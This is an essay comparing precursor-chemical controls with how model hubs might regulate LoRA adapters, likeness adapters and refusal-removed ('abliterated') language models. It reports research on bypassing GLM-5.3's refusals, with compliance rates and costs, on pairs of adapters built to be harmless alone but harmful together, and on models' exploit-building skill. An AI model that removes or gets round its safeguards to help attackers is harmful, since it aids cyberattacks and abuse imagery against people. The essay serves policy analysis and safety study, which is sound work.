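# Regulating AI model components the way precursor chemicals are regulated

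## Precursor chemicals, model adapters and the hubs that share them

A precursor is a chemical that can be used to make a controlled drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon agent. Most precursors are dual-use, meaning they have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, and factories, farms and pharmacies depend on them. Governments therefore seldom ban them outright. Instead, they list the chemicals, limit how much a buyer can take, license sellers, ask buyers what the chemicals are for and watch for unusual orders.

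AI model components shared online raise a similar problem. Some people publish adapters, small files that change what a larger model does and that do nothing on their own. Others publish altered copies of whole models. Most of this material is harmless, but some of it turns a general-purpose model into a tool for abuse, and the sites that host it have to decide what to accept and who can have it. They can draw on decades of experience with precursor chemicals, which are regulated for what they can become, but it is far from obvious how much of that experience carries over. The part-by-part comparison here is an analogy, not a published proposal.

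### Why the law controls an ingredient

Pseudoephedrine relieves a blocked nose, and American pharmacies sell some products containing it without a prescription. People also use it to make methamphetamine. Congress responded with the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which the President signed in March 2006. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces US drug law, put the act into effect that September. The medicine stayed legal, but DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) set daily and 30-day limits on what a shop could sell to one person and required a record of most sales.

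Although methamphetamine was already illegal, controlling a cold remedy used to make it let regulators act through legitimate businesses. Someone who runs a clandestine laboratory will not register with an agency, keep a sales log or turn away a suspicious customer, but a pharmacy chain or chemical wholesaler will, because inspectors can visit its premises and it could lose its business. If illegal producers cannot easily make the ingredient, they have to get it from firms like these, so controls on the firms delay production and reduce the producers' supply. The controls also slightly inconvenience every customer with a cold.

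Congress had accepted that kind of trade-off much earlier, when it created the two American chemical lists in the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988. DEA's *List I and List II Chemicals* says the law was meant to address diversion, the movement of lawful chemicals into illegal production, "without interrupting access to chemicals destined for legitimate commerce".

The lists cover more than precursors in the strict sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Listed Chemicals and Federal Regulation of Controlled Substance Precursors* (2023), List I chemicals, such as pseudoephedrine, have legitimate uses, but illegal producers also use them, and they are important to making the drug. Illegal producers also use List II chemicals, but these need not be important to making the drug. Most are reagents and solvents, including acetone, commonly known as nail-polish remover.

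American law also has a stricter category for substances one step short of the drug. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* sets three conditions for an "immediate precursor". It must be the principal compound used to make a controlled substance, or a compound produced primarily for that use; it must be an immediate chemical intermediary in the process; and controlling it must be necessary to prevent or limit manufacture. Once DEA schedules such a substance, the agency regulates it as a drug and no longer as a listed chemical. This creates a rough scale in which rules get stricter as substances get closer to the drug, from common solvents to compounds with hardly any other purpose. An equivalent scale for AI components would be useful, but there is no agreed one yet.

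Four regimes supply most of the material for the comparison:

- The United Nations drug convention of 1988, in full the Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, obliges its member states to monitor trade in the chemicals in its two tables and to prevent their diversion.
- The US system of List I and List II chemicals, whose current contents appear in the eCFR's *Substances covered*, a section of the online federal regulations, combines registration of businesses, record-keeping and criminal penalties.
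- The European Union's explosives-precursor regulation, number 2019/1148, bars members of the public from buying certain chemicals above set concentrations unless a member state grants them a licence, and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose and in a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

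### Base models, fine-tunes and adapters

The AI models discussed here consist largely of numbers, called weights, arranged in tables (matrices) that the computer multiplies with the user's input. Training means adjusting the weights until the output is good. The first and largest round, pretraining, is the expensive part. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and change, the model is called an open-weight model.

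Anyone who downloads a model can continue training it on their own data. The result is called a fine-tune, and the original is called the base model. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) stressed in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that fine-tuning lets people add capabilities "without the prohibitive expense of pretraining", and that it takes place on the user's own machine, beyond any filter a company might run on its own fine-tuning service.

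Fine-tuning in its full form changes every weight, so each fine-tune is as large as its base. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion weights, that meant 350 gigabytes for every variant. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, offered a way round this that is now the most common kind of adapter. The name stands for low-rank adaptation. Their method leaves the base model's weights frozen and learns only a compact description of the change:

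W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is one weight matrix of the base model, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the matrix that the adapted model in effect uses. B is a tall, narrow matrix with d rows and r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added cell by cell. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and it limits how many independent directions the change can take. The constant α scales the change, and dividing by r keeps its strength roughly steady when the rank changes.

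Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like its base. Training then adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged. The method is based on a guess, which Hu and colleagues then tested, that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself. In GPT-3, where the full rank of a matrix can be 12,288, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough.

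Raschka, who has written a textbook on building language models, uses the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. An adapter of rank r for a d by k matrix needs r × (d + k) numbers. For this matrix, that is 65,536 at rank 8 and 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 at rank 16, or about 0.8% of the original. The rank-16 adapter replaces a full table of 16.8 million changes to the base weights, but the user still needs the base weights themselves.

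Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each variant of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 adapters on only some of the model's matrices. At that size, the base model and a hundred variants take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* shows an adapter for a much smaller language model. It consists of a settings file and a weights file, and the weights file is 6.3 megabytes, about the size of a photograph.

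The meaning of "adapter" has broadened slightly since 2021, when Hu and colleagues used it only for an older technique that inserts extra layers into a model, and presented LoRA as the alternative. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* applies the word to any small set of extra parameters trained on top of a pretrained model, including LoRA. This wider sense is the one that matters for regulation, because the relevant features are that the file is small, separate and useless alone. The documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, confirms that customers must load both the base model and the adapter to run the customised model.

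They can avoid this by merging. Merging an adapter means doing the addition in the formula once for every matrix the adapter covers and saving the result. This produces an ordinary model, as small and fast as the base, with no separate adapter. Anyone who still has B and A can subtract their product to recover the base. Someone who has only the merged file cannot separate the two as easily, though comparing it with the public base would reveal the difference. Merging matters to any control scheme because the same change can circulate as a file of a few megabytes or as part of a model of many gigabytes.

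Users can also load several adapters together. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes adapters as plugins and covers methods for mixing them.

### Where people get them

A model hub is a site where people upload and download models and adapters. Civitai is known mostly for image models, while Hugging Face hosts models of every kind, along with data sets and small applications. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025), a paper on producing adapters automatically, cites both sites for the growing supply of ready-made LoRA adapters, which it treats as a resource for anyone who would rather reuse one than train their own. Publishing an adapter is about as easy as downloading one, since a user with a Hugging Face account can upload it with a single command.

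The first practical problem for any control is Hugging Face's scale. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported that the platform had more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 data sets and 1 million applications, and that over 200,000 companies used it. By comparison, the DEA counts 41 chemicals that Congress brought under control through the 1988 act and its amendments. Spending ten minutes on each of 3 million models would take a reviewer 500,000 hours, or some 250 years of full-time work, and uploads would continue in the meantime.

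Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that announcement. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia hardware. The sale has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the companies still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval.

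Clearance may not be a formality. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, relayed that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The question concerns competition rather than safety, but it bears on the analogy. Precursor control works through businesses between the maker and the user, and it works best where there are few of them. If officials think that one hub could be a bottleneck for trade, controls could presumably be applied there too. One awkward difference is that a chemical wholesaler chooses its stock and knows what is in the drum, whereas a hub takes in what strangers upload, under whatever name and description they give it.

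### Three test cases

Three components illustrate the comparison. Likeness adapters and models with their refusals removed already circulate. The chemistry adapter is hypothetical, and it is a useful example because it is so innocuous.

A likeness adapter makes an image model depict a particular real person. Its maker trains it on photographs of that person, often a few dozen or fewer. Anyone who loads it with the right base model can then ask for that face in any scene the model can draw. People make such adapters of themselves, for portraits or for a comic strip, and an actor might license one to a studio. The same sort of file lets someone produce sexual images of a classmate or a politician who never agreed to it. The formula is the same for all these uses, which differ in who the person is, whether they consented and what the user types.

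Developers train most chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. A refusal-removed model is a copy that someone has edited until it no longer declines, and uploaders often label such copies "abliterated" or "uncensored". In 2023, Chan and colleagues described the usual safety training as fragile and easy to remove. Safety researchers study these models to learn how refusal works, and novelists and security testers use them because ordinary models refuse too many of their legitimate requests. The word "precursor" fits a refusal-removed model only loosely, since it is a complete model that needs no second part. The edit also adds no knowledge that the base model lacked. On the American scale of closeness, the edited model is nearest to an immediate precursor because it is one request away from the harmful output, although it has many other uses and an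 immediate precursor does not.

As a last example, a teacher might train an adapter for a language model on public chemistry textbooks, so that it explains reactions better to first-year students. A model that is better at chemistry could also help someone make something dangerous. Chan and colleagues used chemical attacks by small groups to illustrate how cheaper fine-tuning could make it easier to do harm, though they added that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for that purpose. The textbook adapter is more like acetone than pseudoephedrine, because its ordinary use is widespread and its link to any one harm is weak. A control that restricts it is probably badly designed, but writing a rule that restricts a dangerous chemistry adapter and allows this one is harder than it looks.

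### What a file does not share with a chemical

A chemical reaction consumes its ingredients, so someone who makes methamphetamine from pseudoephedrine has to keep buying more. Each purchase gives a pharmacist another chance to refuse the sale or record it, and an inspector another chance to notice. Someone who downloads an adapter once can use it to make ten thousand images and can pass perfect copies to everyone else for free. Monthly purchase limits, which make sense for pseudoephedrine tablets, therefore make no sense for adapter files.

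Chemical law also uses weight as evidence of a buyer's intent. The U.S. Code lets the Attorney General set threshold amounts for listed chemicals after considering "the quantities normally used for lawful purposes". A family with colds needs a few packets of medicine, while an illegal laboratory needs a great many, so a large order suggests an illegal purpose. The quantity downloaded gives no such evidence for model files, because a hobbyist who wants a fantasy portrait and a harasser both download the same adapter once. A hub would have to learn a user's purpose in some other way or operate without knowing it.

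Chemicals also have to travel through carriers, warehouses and customs posts, where officials can seize them. When a hub deletes a file, it stops its own distribution, but earlier copies remain and people can still make the file again. Few illegal drug producers can set up a plant to make their own ingredients, but users make adapters themselves, and the equipment they need has become steadily cheaper. Hu and colleagues reduced the memory for training a GPT-3 variant from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Chan and colleagues pointed to a later method that combined LoRA with lower-precision weights and cut the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of fifteen. For small image models, a good home computer is enough. Someone who can't get an adapter from a hub can therefore make one in an evening with some photographs or text.

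Some of the differences make oversight easier for the hub. A solvent can be used in thousands of reactions, but an adapter fits only the base model that its maker trained it for, or a close relative with matrices of the same shape. The hub can often identify that base model. It can also log every download automatically, whereas a pharmacy has to ask for a name and write it down. The hub can also recognise an exact copy of a file it has removed.

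A gram of pseudoephedrine yields no more methamphetamine today than it did in 2006, but an adapter's value depends on its base model, and base models keep improving. The adapter file will not work with a new model design, but anyone who kept the textbooks or photographs used to train it can train on them again when a stronger base model appears. A careful reviewer may pass a component as harmless this year, but a successor made from the same data by the same steps may need a different judgment.

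## What happens when an adapter is joined to a model or to another adapter

Users of image models often load two or more adapters at once, perhaps one for a face and one for a watercolour style. The software then adds both sets of weight changes to the base model. *LoRango* (2026), a paper on combining adapters in image models, gives the general rule. In the notation used earlier for a single adapter, it is:

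W′ = W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂

W is again one weight matrix of the base model. B₁A₁ is the first adapter's change to it, and B₂A₂ is the second's. The numbers s₁ and s₂ replace α/r and set the strength of each change. Most software lets the user adjust either one. Because the changes are added to W, the order of loading makes no difference. The sum of two rank-8 changes has rank at most 16, so anyone can save the pair as one somewhat larger adapter and upload that instead.

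The weight changes add up exactly, but their effects on the output usually do not. One reason is that data passes through many layers, and each layer works on what the one before it produced. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by U and the next multiplies by V. The first adapter changes U by D, and the second changes V by E. With both loaded, the two layers together multiply by:

(V + E)(U + D) = VU + VD + EU + ED

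VU is the base model's behaviour, VD is what the first adapter contributes alone, and EU is what the second contributes alone. The last term, ED, appears only when both adapters are present.

The other reason is that a neural network is nonlinear. Between the multiplications it applies a function whose output is not proportional to its input. A simple example is a function that outputs zero until its input passes 1, and then outputs the excess over 1. Suppose the input is 0 in the base model, the first adapter raises it by 0.7 and the second by 0.6. Neither adapter alone changes the output, but together they raise the input to 1.3 and the output to 0.3, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. Current models use smoother functions, but the same thing happens. One adapter can also weaken another's effect, as when a heavy style adapter spoils a likeness that was good without it.

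The worst result of joining an adapter to a model or to another adapter is usually an ugly picture. However, *LoRango* showed experimentally that two adapters can be designed to be harmless alone but make a model misbehave when someone loads both. Inspecting each adapter separately is not enough in such cases, just as it is not enough for binary chemical weapons, whose components form the agent only when they mix.

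### Testing every pair

A hub could in principle test adapters in combination. Suppose it hosts 10,000 adapters for one base model, and each test takes one minute on one processor. Testing each adapter alone would take 10,000 minutes, or about a week. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 possible pairs, and testing them all would take about 95 years.

The hub could finish testing the pairs in five weeks with a thousand processors, so a rich company could do it once. But every new upload would add 10,000 more pairs, which is another week of processor time for a file that took an evening to make. People also load three adapters together. There are about 167 billion possible trios, and testing them would take one processor about 317,000 years. These estimates are too low if adapters are used at more than one strength, or if a minute is too short to provoke the bad behaviour, which it may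 be when the tester doesn't know what to look for.

Nobody will load most of these pairs, though. The hundred most popular adapters make only 4,950 pairs, which one processor could test in three and a half days. Testing them would cover many of the combinations people use by accident, but it would do little to catch two obscure files whose maker tells a private group to load them together.

### The same change on a stronger model

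An adapter is small, so most of what an adapted model can do comes from its base model. For example, an adapter that makes a language model explain its answers like a patient tutor produces good lessons on a strong base, but it doesn't correct the wrong answers of a weak one.

The effect of removing refusals also depends on what the base model can do. Even if the edit is the same, the user gets a working attack on a piece of software only if the base model could already write one. Otherwise, the edited copy will agree to try and then fail.

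Two language models from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) come close to a controlled comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 that August. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the newer model uses the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows pretraining. Both are therefore fine-tunes of one base model.

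Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, examined what GLM-5.3 can do in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Vonk (2026) gives their detailed results in *Open weights, no brakes*. In one test of 100 tasks, the model had to take full control of an open-source program through a flaw in its code. GLM-5.2 scored zero and GLM-5.3 scored 4%. On this test, removing the refusals from GLM-5.2 would not have helped an attacker, but the same edit to GLM-5.3 two months later would have let the attacker succeed occasionally. An adapter made for GLM-5.2 might load on GLM-5.3, since models trained from the same base normally have matrices of the same shape, but it might not work well.

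A score of 4% is weak evidence of progress, but other results agree with it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws and had not intended so large a gain in exploiting them. This also limits the argument from size, because although a small adapter made on a home computer probably adds little ability of its own, a company that trains a model further on a large scale can add a great deal.

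How soon a hub would need to review an adapter recipe again depends on how fast open-weight models improve. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged the hacking skills of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber skills. If that gap holds, an adapter recipe that is harmless on today's open-weight models could, in little more than half a year, be applied to an open-weight base as capable as today's best closed models.

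### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected security defenders because it could build complete exploits without human help. They ran both models in isolated test environments. On ExploitBench, where the targets were known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is too small to show that either model is better at this task.

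In a more realistic test, one researcher pointed GLM-5.3 at a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. Vonk reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with twenty minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

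Other testers found a wider gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models, partly because they scored the results differently. Anthropic counted complete exploits per attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures in August 2026.

| Tester | GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | Closed model in the comparison | Reported by |
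|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% (50 of 410) | 14% (56 of 410), Claude Mythos Preview | Vonk |
| CAISI | 61.1% | 100%, best US score | Vonk |
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0%, Claude Mythos 5 | Baptista and Chen |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, but the open-weight model is behind in every row. It is well ahead of earlier open-weight models, and CAISI called it the most capable one yet for hacking. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by Irregular, an AI security firm, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

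GLM-5.3 normally refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways to get around these refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 trials for each variant. Two left the weights unchanged, and the model complied 64% of the time with one and 92% with the other. The third edited the weights to remove the refusals, and the edited copy complied every time. In a separate check, the edited copy refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with over 90% before the edit, and it did no worse on science questions. Vonk puts the computing cost at about $4,400, or about $1,200 for a team that had done it before. Other people had posted modified versions within days of the model's release.

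Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because, as Vonk points out, it keeps its own weights private and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. None of the three techniques worked on Claude through Anthropic's service, but two of them are impossible there, since one needs the weights and the service does not permit the other. The comparison still helps show what downloading a model allows.

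Sources agree less on whether a model loses ability along with its refusals. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that the procedure is uncertain on the largest models and in many cases makes them perform worse. Fasano and colleagues saw no loss, but they are specialists, and a test of science questions would not catch every kind of damage. Both accounts can be right if the quality of the work varies. A file labelled "uncensored" may then be a nearly intact model or a badly damaged one, so the label does not show how dangerous it is.

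If a hub deleted every refusal-removed copy of GLM-5.3 but kept the original, a user with the simplest of the three techniques would still get help in 64% of attempts. For the hub, that figure may matter more than the edited copy's 100%. The edited copy saves effort and works more reliably, but most of the danger is in the original model, so a rule aimed only at edited copies would miss it. The edit would make more difference if the base model's refusals were harder to get round.

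### Putting back what a developer left out

Refusals are a layer of behaviour on top of what a model knows, which helps to explain why they are so easy to remove. A developer can also try to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. If this works, an adapter that removed the model's refusals would expose little dangerous knowledge.

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on filtering pretraining data. There is a good case for filtering because models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. Several studies from 2025 found that filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but one team found a form of it ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The reviewers suspect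 that details of the method matter. They also note that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare.

The review finds that filtering out whole fields of science or engineering seems to make a model more resistant to later tampering. Filtering for simple tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to answer harmful requests, does not, and neither does filtering for narrow scientific topics. A plausible explanation is that these kinds of filtering take different amounts of training to reverse. A few examples can change a model's tendencies, but someone who wants to restore a missing field has to find the material and train the model on it.

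Removing a whole field from the training data may also make a model worse at legitimate work in that field. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the model's training compute, but it discarded many harmless documents. The problem is harder still in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate harmful from defensive knowledge. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 is discouraging, since training the model to find flaws also made it better at exploiting them.

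Casper and colleagues also do not think any safeguard of this kind is permanent. They write that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make that burdensome. The closest chemical parallel is probably a limit on concentration, which leaves a product on sale in a form that takes more work to misuse. The parallel fails once one person has done the work and posted the result, because everyone else can download it.

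A hub can't establish that an adapter is harmless by checking its training data alone. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that training an open-weight model on harmless-looking outputs can raise its skill at a harmful task. The uploader may not know that the adapter is harmful either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. The teacher with the chemistry textbooks could publish an adapter that explains reactions well but also refuses less often than its base model, without intending the second effect.

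### Harm outside the tests

The findings above concern what models can do in tests, and the added danger in practice may be small. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work takes manual skill, equipment and practice, which a better answer from a model does not supply. If a model gives a novice so little help, an adapter that slightly improves the model probably adds less.

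The trial is the best reason to be cautious about claims that chemistry or biology adapters are dangerous, but it used models from mid-2025, and base models have improved a good deal since. Its participants were novices, so it provides little evidence about people with some training, who may make more use of good advice. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit.

Hacking needs no laboratory, but in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety. More than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert still knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, so the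 lack of public attributions is weak evidence either way.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its annual report on 3 November 2026. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping software companies find far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) added that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

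The NCSC linked the rise to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's own servers. Attackers could turn to them if open-weight models became harder to get, so any estimate of what a control on hubs would achieve has to account for this. The agency also stressed that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which harms organisations that have neglected their updates.

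The NCSC's warning concerns open models in general and doesn't establish that attackers needed adapters or copies with refusals removed. The tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that attackers could often manage without either. The evidence that modified models cause harm is much stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The modification itself matters in this case, and the user needs no laboratory skill or unpatched server to do harm with the modified model.

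## Deciding what goes on a control list, and in what amount

Customs officers cannot judge every drum of chemicals individually, so precursor law relies on lists. A list works only if anyone checking a substance can tell whether it is listed. Lists usually set threshold amounts too, so that people can buy products such as nail-polish remover without filling in a form. A hub that wanted to control only some adapters would also need a way to identify them, and probably a threshold below which it would not act.

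### How a chemical gets onto the UN's tables

Article 12 of the UN drug convention sets out the procedure for listing a chemical (United Nations, 1988). A member state or the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the expert body that monitors the UN drug treaties, can start it by notifying the Secretary-General that a chemical may belong in Table I or Table II. The Secretary-General forwards the notification to the member states for comment, and the Board then assesses the chemical.

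The Board can recommend a listing if it finds that illicit producers frequently use the chemical, and that the drugs they make cause health or social problems serious enough to warrant international action. In making these findings, it must consider "the extent, importance and diversity of the licit use", and how easily lawful users and illicit producers could each switch to another chemical. Its assessment must include a listing's likely effect on both groups.

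The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides whether to list a chemical. It has to accept the Board's scientific findings but can weigh any other relevant factor. A listing needs the votes of two-thirds of all the Commission's members, which is at least 36 according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's guide *Scheduling Procedures under the International Drug Control Conventions* (2020). A state that is absent therefore has the same effect as one that votes no. The decision takes full effect 180 days after the Secretary-General informs governments, and any member state can meanwhile ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review it. Taking a chemical off the tables requires the same steps.

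BMK glycidic acid, which illicit producers use to make amphetamine and methamphetamine, is a recent example. INCB's *Notification from the President of the International Narcotics Control Board* (2023) dates the first known incidents to 2012. In May 2023 the Board decided to seek a listing, and in June it notified the Secretary-General. Governments received a questionnaire in July, and 55 had replied by November, none with an objection. The Commission voted in March 2024, and the result was 50 to 0 according to running notes from the session, CND Blog's *Item 5. Implementation of the international drug control treaties (Tuesday morning)* (2024).

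The vote therefore came ten months after the Board's decision and about twelve years after the first incident, and governments then had another six months to prepare. This was also an easy case, because the Board knew of no lawful use for the acid apart from small amounts in research, so no industry had a reason to resist. According to notes from another meeting in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional*, one speaker called international listing "reactive rather than proactive" and said that getting from identifying a substance to a vote takes several months to a year at best. The two older UN drug treaties allow provisional controls while a decision is pending, but UNODC's guide describes no such step for precursors.

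### How much lawful use counts

A chemical can be listed in the tables even if it has wide lawful uses. As at 3 December 2024, Table I had 28 entries and Table II had 8, including acetone, toluene and sulphuric acid, which industry uses in huge quantities (United Nations, 2024). According to INCB, the only difference between the two tables at present is that a government can demand notice before anyone exports a Table I chemical to its territory.

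Lawful use matters more when governments decide how to control a listed chemical. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would replace the EU's rules on drug precursors, puts widely traded chemicals such as acetone in a category controlled only when traded across the EU's external border. The Commission argues that strict measures would be "very cumbersome" for industry and authorities and would do little to reveal suspicious activity. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA, also examines how controls might affect chemical companies, drug makers and researchers when it assesses a precursor.

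Applying the treaty's criteria to model files is a useful exercise, though nobody seems to have proposed it. The textbook chemistry adapter does not meet them, because there is no evidence that people frequently use such adapters to do harm. Modified image models probably do, because people often use them to make child abuse imagery, but that finding covers a broad class, and most likeness adapters may be harmless. Language models with their refusals removed are the hardest to classify. The treaty's criterion on alternatives counts against listing them, because attackers can often get around the refusals of an unedited model such as GLM-5.3. A hub that listed the edited copies would therefore have to explain what it expected to gain.

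A hub could make such a decision in an afternoon because it doesn't need the votes of 36 governments. It would also lack the features that make the UN procedure slow: a published assessment, a chance for those affected to comment, and a body that can reverse the decision.

### Chemicals on a watch list

Most chemicals that turn up in illicit drug production are in neither table. INCB's *Precursors* (2025) counted 147 chemicals in the more than 500 incidents that governments reported through the Board's platform in a year, and fewer than 15% of those chemicals were under international control. The Board covers part of the gap with its limited international special surveillance list. A chemical can go on this list without a Commission vote if there is substantial information that illicit producers use it.

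The surveillance list comes with recommended actions for authorities and companies, but it does not bring a chemical under the treaty's controls. According to INCB slides, the list's "extended definitions" cover common derivatives of a chemical and other substances that someone could convert into a controlled precursor. The additions in 2024 and 2025 included cutting agents, which dealers use to bulk out a drug, and precursors of nitazenes, a group of synthetic opioids.

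For a hub, the equivalent would be a list of adapters that stay available while its staff watch for complaints about them. Such a list would barely affect harmless users, so it is a reasonable place for components whose danger is plausible but unproven. It could also include components that were weak when they appeared but might not be on next year's base model.

### Listing whole families

A designer precursor is a close relative of a controlled chemical, made to get around the controls. Listing chemicals one at a time works poorly against designer precursors. The European Commission says in its proposal that producers can "tweak some molecules" and produce a new precursor faster than officials can list it.

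For BMK glycidic acid, the UN listed the chemical's relatives in advance. Seizures up to early 2023 had involved the acid and its methyl ester, a slightly altered version. The Board proposed listing seven further esters "to prevent an instant shift". One of the seven turned up in a seizure that August, while the listing procedure was under way. Nobody had reported a seizure of the other six, but illicit producers could have used them in the same way with the same equipment.

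It is hard to argue that producers "frequently" use a chemical that no one has ever seized, so the Board relied instead on a March 2022 Commission resolution that encouraged this kind of early action. INCB (2023) made the same case for a precursor of MDMA (ecstasy), adding six more esters without waiting for seizures. The Commission approved them all. It still voted on each BMK ester separately, and the tables name each one in a footnote so that a customs officer can look it up.

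Both UN tables also have a general rule that covers the salts of any listed chemical, including salts no one has thought of. The only exception is for the salts of hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Without it, governments would be monitoring the trade in table salt, because sodium chloride is a salt of hydrochloric acid. A general description will nearly always include something absurd, and its drafters have to find it beforehand.

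The European Commission's proposal would extend this approach to designer precursors. Officials could list a group by describing a base molecule and a limited number of precise changes to it, and would exempt any member of the group found to have a lawful use beyond research. The Commission also considered allowing a wider range of changes, but expected largely the same results at a higher cost, and some member states doubted they could enforce it. Even the narrower version would raise enforcement costs by about 10%, and companies would pay a one-off total of about €7.7 million to make sure they sell none of the newly listed substances.

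Companies told the European Commission that they could accept a ban if they could identify the banned substances without doubt, ideally by CAS number, the registry code for a single chemical substance. The Commission's draft *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025) name 14 esters in the BMK and MDMA families but give a CAS number for only three of them. The section for groups of substances described in general terms was still blank.

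### Listing a part by what it does in combination

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, along with close relatives and last-stage precursors, if they have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that also pose a risk but that industry makes in bulk. The rules are generally lighter for chemicals with more peaceful uses. Each member state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, while a plant that makes a Schedule 3 chemical need not declare it until output passes 30 tonnes a year.

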